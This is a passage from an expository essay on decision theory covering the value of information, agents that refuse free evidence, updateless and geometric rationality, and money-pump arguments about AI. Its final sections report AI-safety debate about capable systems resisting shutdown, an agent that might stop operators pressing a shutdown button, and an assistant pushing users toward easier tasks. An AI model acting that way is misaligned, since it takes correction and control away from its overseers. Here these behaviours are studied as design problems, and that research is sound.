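| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Going out has an expected utility of 7, so without more information they stay in and get 8. If they can find out whether it is raining, they will stay in when it is and go out when it isn't, which has an expected utility of ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 10, or about 9.3. But if the day is windy, the information leaves them worse off, because they go out and get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that such losses don't outweigh the gains on average.

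Skyrms makes the other assumptions of Good's proof explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not change the facts that matter to the choice. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.

### The agent that declines to learn

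Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues in the other direction that an agent whose preferences violate independence will refuse free information in some situation. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to a mixture of A and C in the same proportion. It has to choose one of the mixtures, and can first find out whether C has come up. If C has come up, it gets C whatever it does. If not, only A and B are left, and it will take A. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the mixture of A and C. The agent prefers the mixture of B and C, which it can choose if it doesn't find out, so it refuses the information.

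Buchak's cautious agent, which squares probabilities, does this in Allais's first problem. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) works through the case with smaller prizes. The agent can choose between Gambles 1 and 2 now, or first learn whether it is on the 11% branch, where the gambles differ. On that branch it would take L, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of five million.

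| | On the 89% branch | On the 11% branch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, then learn | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| Learn, then choose | 1 million | L | 0.9901 |

The agent declines to learn the news, and would pay to stop anyone about to tell it, just as it paid the trader. In Allais's other problem, the agent wouldn't mind the same news, but Frieda, who prefers a sure million to L, would refuse it. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that anyone with Allais's preferences will want to avoid the news in one of the two problems. Pettigrew shows the same for people with Ellsberg's preferences and the news of whether the ball is yellow.

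The decision tree here is the same as the trader's, but nobody has to exploit the agent, so the situation is easier to imagine in ordinary life. For example, a buyer might turn down a free survey of a house because they expect that a good report would make them want to take a risk they would now rather avoid.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence. Evidence is misleading when it makes it reasonable to do something that turns out worse than what one would otherwise have done, as when one goes out on the windy day. If the cautious agent hears that it is on the 11% branch, it gives up a million for L and has a one in eleven chance of ending up with nothing. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would accept that risk, but the cautious agent gives the worst outcome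 more weight.

Wakker considers the agent's refusal "fully rational" and stresses that the agent does not fear the truth. The argument does not cover people who refuse news because it would upset them, make them responsible for something or take effort to absorb. Parents who decline a prenatal test out of dread are one example. Wakker thinks a model should include such reasons explicitly. The argument also does not assume dynamic consistency. The agent may wish that it would take B later, but it predicts that it will take A and cannot commit to B in advance.

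### The commentaries of 1989

The journal that published Wakker's paper printed three commentaries on it the following year. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker uses a single draw to settle both mixtures. If each mixture has its own draw, the agent may welcome the news.

For example, suppose Frieda must choose between Gamble 3, an 11% chance of a million, and Gamble 4, an 11% chance of L. If one draw settles both gambles, she refuses to learn the result before choosing, because after a successful draw she would take the million instead of L. If there are two independent draws and she can see both results first, she takes Gamble 3 if its draw has succeeded, and otherwise takes Gamble 4 if its draw has. This gives her an 11% chance of a million and an additional 8.9% chance of five million. Without seeing the results,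 her best option would be a 10% chance of five million, so she would almost certainly want to see them.

Separate draws don't help the cautious agent in Allais's first problem. Gamble 1 pays a million whatever its draw, so only news about Gamble 2 is useful, and that news again leads the agent to take L whenever it can. Sobel therefore argues that a violator will refuse information in some set-ups but not all. Wakker replied that the paper had claimed no more than this.

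Irving LaValle, a decision analyst, agreed with Wakker and thought that violators had even worse problems. An agent that satisfies independence can cut off a decision tree at a convenient point and replace the rest with a single value. A violator can't, because what it wants on one branch may depend on all the others. To trust its first choice, it would need a tree containing everything about the future that it cares about. This is a serious practical problem and gives violators a reason to simplify, but it doesn't prove that they are irrational.

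David Kelsey's commentary contains the most important objection. Kelsey imagines someone who may carry a gene that would kill them at around 40, and who declines a test to avoid spending the years until then knowing they will die young. The result would not change anything they could do. Wakker's argument seems to imply that this person is irrational, which is hard to believe. Wakker answered that the person should be indifferent to the test if knowing the result affected neither their actions nor their utility, but that in Kelsey's example it does seem to affect their utility. That is a fair reply about this person, but as Wakker had already admitted in the original paper, the argument may look circular if every reasonable refusal turns out to involve a hidden loss of utility.

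Kelsey also noticed that in Wakker's example, an expected utility maximiser would pay nothing to learn whether C has come up, because it prefers the same mixture before and after hearing the news. The violator's supposed mistake is therefore to avoid news that an expected utility maximiser is indifferent to hearing.

### Whether refusing is irrational in itself

The cautious agent's refusal makes sense given what it expects to do, just as its payment to the trader did. In the reply to the commentaries, Wakker conceded that there is something trivial in observing that an agent prefers in advance what it prefers in advance. The refusal is grounds for criticism only if we also accept the principle that a rational agent never refuses free information.

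Good's theorem can't justify this principle, because its proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Kelsey found the principle attractive but thought it should follow from something more basic. Pettigrew derives it from the sure-thing principle by arguing that, whatever you learn, you will then think your new choice at least as good as the one you would have made without the information. You would be glad of the information in every case, so by the sure-thing principle you should want it now.

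The cautious agent's refusal to find out is strange because the agent would never regret having accepted the information, at least until it saw how L turned out. On the 11% branch it would be glad to know, because it could exchange its million for something it likes better. On the 89% branch the news would make no difference. Many people will find the refusal hard to defend. But an agent with Allais's preferences rejects the step from "no worse in either case and better in one" to "better overall", so the strangeness of refusing gives it no new reason to change its mind.

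There are also good reasons to refuse free information. Someone who wants to use a coin toss to allocate a good fairly should not look at the coin before deciding who gets the good if it lands heads. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that if caring about chances in this way is permissible, citing the resulting refusals as evidence against it begs the question. Skyrms gives an example in which the reason for refusing has nothing to do with the weighting of risk. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Followers of evidential decision theory, who judge an act by how good the news of having done it would be, take only the opaque box. They would turn down a free look inside it first, because they expect that they would take both boxes after looking, which is a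 sign that the opaque box is empty.

As a compromise, Buchak suggested that refusing evidence can be a rational way to pursue one's goals but still a failure in one's duties as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this position is unstable. If an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes when pursuing money, it seems natural to allow the same when the agent pursues accurate beliefs. They prove that avoiding evidence will then sometimes be the agent's best option, even by the standard of accuracy. They leave open whether this result makes avoiding evidence respectable or discredits giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

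Looking at the coin would spoil the toss even for a fair-minded giver with perfect self-control, whereas the cautious agent has reason to avoid the news only because it expects to take L after hearing it. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a resolute agent has no reason to refuse the news, since it can listen, keep its million on either branch and end up with the same value of 1. Wakker's argument therefore applies only to violators who expect to choose afresh after hearing the news.

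## Agents that choose a whole policy in advance

Researchers who study idealised artificial agents also came to doubt that an agent should choose afresh each time it learns something. They started from different puzzles, which arise because a program can run in several copies and someone who has read its code may be able to predict what it will do. For such agents, the independence axiom can cause problems even if nobody is cautious, disappointed or concerned with fairness. Most of this work appeared on LessWrong.

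### Two copies and three buttons

If a program runs in two places, each copy may know everything about the world except which copy it is. This is an example of indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that independence doesn't make sense for this kind of uncertainty. The usual defence of the axiom is that only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what we want in this one. But two places in the same world are both actual, so what happens in one can change what happens in the other or how much it is worth.

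In Dai's example, someone is copied in their sleep. The original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The aim is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Since the two people reason alike, they press the same button.

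| Button | The original gets | The copy gets | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | ½ |
| B | B | B | ½ |
| C | A | B | 1 |

They should both press C. Neither knows whether they are the original, so for each of them C is an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. If the outcomes are "I get A" and "I get B", each prefers the lottery ½A + ½B to getting either vaccine for certain. The doctor who would rather toss a coin than pick a patient had the same pattern of preferences, which violates independence.

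Dai argues that "I get A" has no utility of its own, because its worth depends on what the other person gets. If we instead list what happens to both people, each button has the same result whoever presses it. The conflict with independence then disappears, but the probability of being the original no longer has any use. This redescription of the outcomes is easy to accept because the person cares about both bodies from the start, so the example is weak evidence against the axiom. It is better evidence against judging an act only by what it does where the agent happens to be, because the agent here should evaluate the instruction "press C" as carried out in both rooms.

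### From acts to policies

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Dai's post, claimed that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty and proposed choosing a whole strategy, with each act as one part of it. Dai published updateless decision theory two months later and, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, described it as partly a result of this discussion. An updateless agent judges policies from a standpoint before any observation, then follows the best one. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation.

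Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $250, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin lands tails, an agent that considers only what can still happen sees a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $250 − ½ × $100 = $75, while the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

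One of Dai's readers thought that the agent should keep its money because the game was over, and that possible futures only seem to interact when someone has modelled them badly. It is odd to hand over $100 for a payment that can no longer arrive, and an agent that does so gives up tree separability. But it doesn't violate independence, which concerns lotteries with a common part. The policies of paying and refusing have no common part, because the agent gets $250 on heads if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse.

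### Garrabrant's charge against utility theory

In a 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of ideal agents, drew the much stronger conclusion that the discovery of updateless agents should have shown that utility theory was a mistake. As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation you "stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Garrabrant's example was a passage about a choice like Allais's by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, in which the reader is supposed to look only at the remaining 90% chance of five million dollars after a coin toss. Garrabrant replied that reflectively stable agents, which wouldn't want to change how they make decisions, don't narrow their concerns in this way.

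The charge applies to the arguments from sequences of choices. Hammond's theorem and the money pump both use tree separability, and Wakker's agent refuses information because it expects to choose afresh after receiving it. It is less clear whether the charge refutes the axiom itself as well as these arguments for it.

Garrabrant had proposed an alternative a few weeks earlier. Geometric rationality treats an agent as a collection of parts with different aims. Each part i has a utility function uᵢ with values between 0 and 1, and a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of a lottery L is

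V(L) = (E_L[u₁])^w₁ × … × (E_L[uₙ])^wₙ,

where E_L[uᵢ] is the expected utility of L for part i. Each part takes an ordinary average over what might happen, and the agent then takes a geometric mean over the parts. If there is only one part, this is expected utility theory. With several, the value falls to zero if any of them is certain to get nothing, so the agent has a reason to share.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like best. The utilities below are invented, and Alice and Bob have equal weight.

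| | Alice | Bob | The couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.447 |
| California | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.635 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.600 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. Mixed with an 80% chance of California, however, Atlanta becomes the better choice. Bob is already doing well on average, so the couple can afford to give Alice her city if the offer doesn't come. That violates independence. (The plan with Atlanta in it even beats California for certain, because it gives Alice a chance of something she wants.)

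Suppose the offer doesn't come, and the couple can pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they worked out their preference from scratch, they would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuses, because Bob has already had his share in the worlds where they went to California. The mother gave her son the same reason for refusing to toss again for the treat.

The example would be more persuasive if a couple were clearly a single agent. We expect two people to strike bargains, and a bargain can be fair without being what either of them prefers. If Bob could pay Alice enough to compensate her for living in Boston, both might prefer that to Atlanta, so the example also has to assume that money can't make up for her loss. But the difference between a bargain and a preference may be less clear for artificial agents. Dai raised the possibility that agents able to examine each other's code would adopt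 one compromise set of preferences, which need not take the form of expected utility.

Dai gave an earlier example in which one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. If they built a successor to maximise the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. A fair coin toss between the goals could satisfy both. The pair would then prefer the toss to pursuing either goal outright, which violates independence. After the toss, though, they could build an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the winning goal, so only their agreement has to violate the axiom.

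### What updatelessness leaves open

The couple judges policies from the standpoint they had before the news about the job, and scores them with a geometric mean. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), the sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, separates these two choices and points out that taking a geometric mean doesn't make an agent updateless. An updateless agent doesn't have to use a geometric mean either. Dai's updateless theory used expected utility, with a note calling it a placeholder for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics. Under functional decision theory, a later related theory, agents also maximise expected utility.

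Benja Fallenstein's 2012 argument in *Why you must maximize expected utility* shows how natural the combination is. A genie, or very powerful AI, acts on a user's behalf. It can survey every possible lookup table specifying an action for each situation, so its only choice is which table to follow. The user has to supply a formula that ranks the tables. Fallenstein argues that this formula must satisfy independence if it is to steer the future in a consistent direction.

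In the bet used for the argument, a powerful being called Omega will toss a fair coin, and you must say now whether you bet on heads or tails. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case you get a science fiction book whatever you chose. You would bet on heads if you knew Omega was still there, and you wouldn't care if you knew it had left, so you should bet on heads. Fallenstein compares this with the rule that if one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it unchanged, you should already think the hypothesis more likely than you do. In the same way, if one result would make a plan look better and the other no worse, you should already like the plan more.

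Fallenstein's conclusion suits an updateless agent, because the genie never reconsiders. The argument for it is more open to Garrabrant's charge, because it relies on how the bet would look once you knew that Omega was there, and on the assumption that the book is then irrelevant. Someone who thinks that branches can matter to each other may reject that assumption, but they would have no reason to in this example, because a book you don't receive has no bearing on a bet for $10,000. To break the axiom, they need a case where the other branch gives them a reason, as the chance of California does if the couple cares about fairness.

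Some algebra shows what updatelessness contributes. Suppose the agent may make observation k with probability P(k), and its policy then prescribes act aₖ. The expected utility of the policy is

Σₖ P(k) × EU(aₖ given k).

If nobody predicts the agent's policy, each term in the policy's expected utility depends only on the act in its own branch. The best policy therefore consists of the best act for each observation, and an updateless maximiser behaves like one that chooses after each observation. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on the act planned for tails, so the two agents behave differently, though both maximise expected utility.

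An agent violates independence only if it scores policies so that one branch's contribution depends on another branch even when nobody is predicting the agent. Buchak's cautious agent, which squares probabilities, scores policies this way. If it were updateless, it would keep its million in the trader's tree, because that policy is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.9901. It needs both its attitude to risk and its updatelessness to violate the axiom.

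*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* makes the same point by giving three updateless agents the $250 version of counterfactual mugging. The third has $1,000 in savings, and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth.

| How the agent scores policies | Smallest prize that makes paying worthwhile | With a prize of $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | more than $100 | pays |
| Squared probabilities | more than $300 | refuses |
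| Expected logarithm of wealth | more than about $111 | pays |

All three of these agents choose their policies in advance, but only two obey independence. They may also differ from resolute agents, which update and then carry out an earlier plan. An updateless agent needn't have made a plan, because it can work out after seeing the coin which policy would have been best beforehand.

### Maximising growth

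*On The Independence Axiom* claims that a second line of research has independently reached Garrabrant's conclusion. In a well-known example from the physicist Ole Peters, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. Average wealth grows by 5% with each toss, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left. The average over all possible runs is about 131 times the starting wealth because a few extremely lucky runs raise it.

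Peters's growth maximiser averages the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and averages wealth itself when they are fixed amounts. The essay counts this switch as a safe violation of independence.

Peters's coin is no problem for expected utility theory. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a statistician's blog post, quotes an account in which the bet has positive expected utility, so accepting it looks obvious. The expected utility is positive if utility is proportional to money. But for an agent with logarithmic utility, the expected change in utility is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05, so the agent turns down the bet without violating any axiom.

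One reader of the essay argued that the growth maximiser always makes the same choices as an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. Such an agent obeys independence, and only its policy changes with the circumstances. The essay's author called this the most common misunderstanding of the theory, because the two agents choose differently when gains and losses are fixed amounts. Suppose someone with $1,000 can take an even bet to win $600 or lose $500. The bet gains $50 on average, so the growth rule for fixed amounts recommends it. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses, because it values taking the bet the same as having about $894 for certain, which is less than the $1,000 it already has.

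The reader replied that the agents agree when bets are small, since the logarithm is then almost a straight line. When bets are large, the logarithm seems to serve the goal of growth better, because a player who loses $500 twice has nothing left to grow. The author answered that growth means something different in each process, and that other processes can give results far from both rules. So the agents can disagree, but when they do, the growth rule seems to be the worse guide to growth.

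Another reader objected that the theory can't compare every pair of lotteries, because no single transformation of wealth suits both proportional and fixed gains. If so, the theory violates completeness and may not violate independence. The author responded by using a different transformation for each lottery. That gives each lottery a score, but the scores have different units. Suppose two investments start at $1,000, and one grows by 2% a round while the other grows by $30 a round. The second is ahead after ten rounds, by $1,300 to $1,219, but the first is ahead after fifty, by $2,692 to $2,500. Ranking them requires a time horizon or some other rule for converting percentages into dollars.

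A further objection was that keeping to a plan doesn't show that an agent violates independence, since expected utility maximisers keep to their plans too. The essay would need a case in which an agent keeps to its plan but would choose differently if it judged its situation afresh. When another reader raised Gustafsson's complaint about resolute agents, the author replied that the growth maximiser prefers the same strategy at every point, because its preference was always about the whole path. That answers the complaint, but it also implies that the agent never prefers another choice, so the growth maximiser isn't the case the essay needs.

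The author's best argument for violating independence was a direct example. The common part is a series of bets, and the remaining branch offers a choice between the $600-or-$500 bet and doing nothing. If the bets in the common part are proportional, the logarithm is the right measure for the whole process, and the agent should do nothing. If they are fixed, the agent should accept the $600-or-$500 bet. An agent that followed this rule would violate independence, but it has no reason to follow it. If the agent reaches the choice, the bets in the common part never take place, and if its later opportunities are the same in both versions, its wealth will grow in the same way after either choice. Another reader asked what the theory recommends to someone who doesn't yet know which kind of bets they will face. Independence is about such mixtures, and the theory has no settled way to score them.

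In the sequel, the author describes growth maximisation as a family of rules, one for each environment, and accepts that each rule coincides with expected utility within a fixed environment. The author also notes that scoring gambles by growth doesn't determine whether an earlier plan should bind a later choice. Both points weaken the claim that Peters and Garrabrant converged on the same result.

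The essay also gives a more intuitive argument for letting the common part matter. If you have a 90% chance of a million, the author suggests, you can use the other 10% for a gamble that might halve your wealth, but if you have a 90% chance of nothing, you should take a safe $5,000 instead. One reader pointed out that the gamble carries the same 5% risk of halving your wealth in both cases, and that the million doesn't cover the loss if it happens. Another noticed that Allais's choosers do the opposite, playing safe when the common part is a million and gambling when it is nothing. If considering the whole lottery can justify either pattern, it doesn't yet give us a reason to prefer one.

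### When many gambles add up

Stuart Armstrong had argued in 2009 that the choice between theories often makes little practical difference. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The agent starts with a utility scale, and a lottery's mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are in units of that scale. The first condition is that a lottery with very little spread is nearly as good as getting its mean for certain. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ is better than a sure (1 − ε)μ. The second is that the agent doesn't love risk, so no lottery with a positive mean is better than getting that mean for certain.

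Suppose the agent will be offered n independent lotteries, each with a mean of β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. Together they have a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. As n grows, the standard deviation becomes tiny compared with the mean, so the agent prefers accepting them all to a sure (1 − ε)nβ. If it refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, its mean would be at most (1 − ε)nβ, and since it isn't risk-loving, it would value the lotteries it accepted at no more than their mean. With enough lotteries, it must therefore accept nearly all of them, as an expected utility maximiser would. Armstrong extends the result to lotteries with different means, as long as every mean is above some fixed positive amount.

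Buchak's cautious agent meets both conditions. Let its utility be proportional to money, and offer it even bets that win $2 or lose $1.

| Number of bets | Mean | Standard deviation | Value to the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | about 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 150 | about 4,915 |

The agent refuses a single bet, and it accepts a hundred only if it evaluates them together, as a policy. If it chooses afresh each time, it will refuse the last bet whatever it has won so far. Foreseeing that, it will treat the second-last bet as a single bet too and refuse it, and so on back to the first, so it wins nothing. In Armstrong's setting, then, the agents that come to resemble expected utility maximisers are those that choose whole policies, not those that keep updating.

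The limits on independence and spread are essential. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz describes someone with £1 who can stake everything on each toss of a fair coin, tripling the stake on heads and losing it on tails. If utility is proportional to money, then under expected utility theory they should keep betting, although ruin is practically certain in the long run. After ten tosses, the mean is about £58 and the standard deviation about £1,844. The spread grows faster than the mean because each stake depends on the earlier results.

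*On The Independence Axiom* criticises Armstrong for leaving out compounding of this kind. The theorem does leave it out, but that does little to help the case against expected utility. When an agent stakes the same fraction of its wealth each time, and never all of it, the changes in the logarithm of its wealth add up and have limited spread. If the agent's utility is logarithmic in wealth, Armstrong's argument applies again, and the agent comes to act like a maximiser of expected log wealth. Compounding changes which utility function the agent should use, but the agent should still maximise that function's expected value.

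The theorem is harder to apply to a single very large gamble. Someone who will be offered a million only once in their life has no other gambles of that size to combine it with. An updateless agent with Allais's preferences could therefore satisfy both of Armstrong's conditions and still choose Gambles 1 and 4.

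## What money pumps show about artificial agents

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, and writers on AI risk have used them to predict what future machines will be like. These writers reason that a capable system won't keep preferences that lead it to give things up for nothing, and that only expected utility maximisers are safe from such losses, so capable systems should act as if they maximise expected utility. Many go on to conclude that such systems will pursue goals, gather power and resources to achieve them, and resist being shut down.

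*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) describes someone whose preferences among places are circular, so they keep taking taxis from one to the next. To stop wasting time, they have to rank the places consistently, but any consistent ranking will do.

The argument combines three claims: agents that violate the axioms can be exploited and are therefore irrational; capable systems are unlikely to be irrational in this way; and we can predict a good deal about what a system will do once we know that it maximises expected utility.

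### What the theorems prove

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim about exploitation. None of them proves that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem derive a utility function from axioms and don't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding bad policies to maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

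The claim seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which presents its argument about risky choices as a simpler version of a 1987 proof by Green. Green assumed every axiom except independence and described the result as "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

The dispute is partly over what to call a coherence theorem. Thornley doesn't deny that agents with certain preferences lose money in certain decision trees, but the losses follow only from further assumptions about how the agent chooses. The crucial assumption for independence is tree separability. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, rejects the book's whole chain of arguments because updateless agents don't satisfy tree separability. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also doubt that rationality requires it. A designer can build an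 agent that violates tree separability, but that doesn't protect every agent that violates independence from money pumps. Buchak's cautious agent, for example, still pays the trader unless it also keeps to its plans.

### Agents that can't compare everything

Thornley's other objection concerns completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent has complete preferences, so the project needs a separate argument for completeness.

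Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If adding the dollar still leaves them with no preference, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering an agent who has the egg a swap for the album, and then a swap of the album for the egg minus a dollar.

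```
□──keep──── egg
│
└──swap──□──keep──── album
         └──swap──── egg, minus 1 dollar
```

The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and lose a dollar, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the decision tree, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

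Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalized this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For naive choosers, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Sophisticated choosers are safe without that condition, and resolute choosers are safe because they never depart from a plan that was acceptable at the start.

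These results don't protect everyone who violates independence. In the trader's tree, Buchak's agent prefers L to a million and prefers 995,000 to Gamble 2, so it has no gap at either point. Thornley's policy wouldn't stop it from taking L after turning down 995,000, because the agent prefers L to 995,000. The agent would still expect to take L, so it would still pay. Gustafsson assumes completeness throughout, but the pump against a straightforward reversal doesn't seem to need it. Only the argument for the rest of the axiom needs completeness, because an agent with a gap between two mixtures gives a trader no reversal to exploit.

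Petersen's agents also differ from Buchak's in that they obey the strict form of independence, though they violate completeness. Under uncertainty, Petersen represents an agent by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. If every function ranks X above Y, and both are mixed with the same Z, then every function still ranks the mixture with X above the mixture with Y.

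Agents that satisfy independence can still make Allais's choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, on which those choices come from incomparable options. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. Both assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning a million, but they disagree about the utility of winning five million.

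| | If u(5) = 1.02 | If u(5) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.992 | 1.09 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.102 | 0.20 |

The two functions rank the gambles in each pair differently, so the agent has no preference in either pair. It may pick Gamble 1 for safety and Gamble 4 for the larger prize. In the trader's tree, it never has to pay, because both functions rank keeping the million above having 995,000. These answers to Allais's questions therefore don't show whether a trader can exploit the agent.

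### How much a capable system would lose

Gustafsson concludes that rational agents must satisfy the axioms. Thornley points out that the conclusion about AI is instead a prediction that advanced systems will satisfy them. When critics object that nobody meets traders who run money pumps, Gustafsson can reply that rationality doesn't depend on luck. But this reply doesn't support the prediction, because what people build depends on how often a system would lose, how much it would lose and what it would cost to prevent the losses.

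Zhi-Xuan and colleagues follow the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that satisfying the axioms can have serious drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and control the right options. It is usually easier to take the agent's money by deceiving it, and consistent preferences don't protect against fraud. Company boards vote by majority, which can rank three options in a circle, yet companies run this way survive in competitive markets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power can comply with the axioms without settling for an approximation.

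This is persuasive about a single agent that makes occasional deals. Software may be more exposed, because traders can question a widely used model thousands of times to learn its preferences, and every copy will make the same mistake. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that if a model's choices are circular, the other side of a deal could keep extracting money from the person the model works for. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker conclusion than the original argument's, that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. That is much easier to believe than a guarantee that every capable system will end up satisfying the axioms.

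In the case of independence, however, the pressure doesn't clearly lead to expected utility. Suppose Buchak's agent could rewrite itself before meeting the trader. If it made itself resolute, so that it kept its plans, it would end up with the whole million. If it became an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities, it would take L when offered, and it now considers that worse than paying the trader. So by its own standards, becoming resolute is a better change than becoming an expected utility maximiser.

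A developer that runs a system through millions of small transactions cares about the average result and, as Armstrong's theorem suggests, has good reason to train the system to maximise it. If it does, the system will come to obey independence because of what the developer wants, even if no trader ever threatens to exploit it.

### Whether software can bind itself to a plan

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice because a person who keeps to a plan must either act against their preferences or change them, and changing them may have drawbacks. These objections seem weaker for software, because a developer can write the later choice into the program before the first offer arrives, at almost no cost. Even a sophisticated agent that can edit its own code should write in the later choice if doing so costs less than the trader's 5,000.

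This doesn't prove that keeping the plan would be rational if the agent were free to reconsider. The edit removes the later choice, as the trader's promise does, but more easily. That is enough for the prediction about AI, because the agent keeps its million without changing its attitude to risk.

The advantage depends on the kind of software. A language model produces each step of its output from the text so far, so a plan written earlier influences the next step but doesn't fix it. To bind the model to a plan, its developers would have to build the commitment into the surrounding code or train the model to stick to its plans.

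An agent's commitment to a plan can also work against its operators. Thornley has proposed making AI systems easier to shut down by giving them preferential gaps between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times. Such a system would have no reason to spend resources influencing the button. In comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule might settle on one plan at the start and then act as if its preferences were complete. If that plan involved the button staying unpressed, the agent might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that preferential gaps alone aren't enough to prevent this and that the other conditions in Thornley's proposal have to do so.

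Petersen denied that the agent's preferences really become complete. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Petersen is right about the mule, but Wentworth was concerned with what the system does once it has set off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want gaps in an assistant's preferences for a related reason. An assistant that cares about its success in every task has an incentive to persuade users to give it easier tasks. They suggest giving it complete preferences within each task but no preferences between courses of events in which it has different tasks. These proposals violate completeness on purpose, so their designers would consider training a failure if it produced a perfect expected utility maximiser.

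### If outcomes are whole histories

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a capable system does end up maximising expected utility, this alone tells us little about its behaviour, because we can describe almost any system, even one that does nothing, as maximising some utility function.

The difficulty is clearest if outcomes are whole histories (complete courses of events). *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays $1 to move from city A to city B, $1 to move back, and so on a thousand times. They may have got exactly what they paid for if they care about the route rather than where they end up, even though their preferences seem circular. A money pump works only if the options the trader offers match what the agent values.

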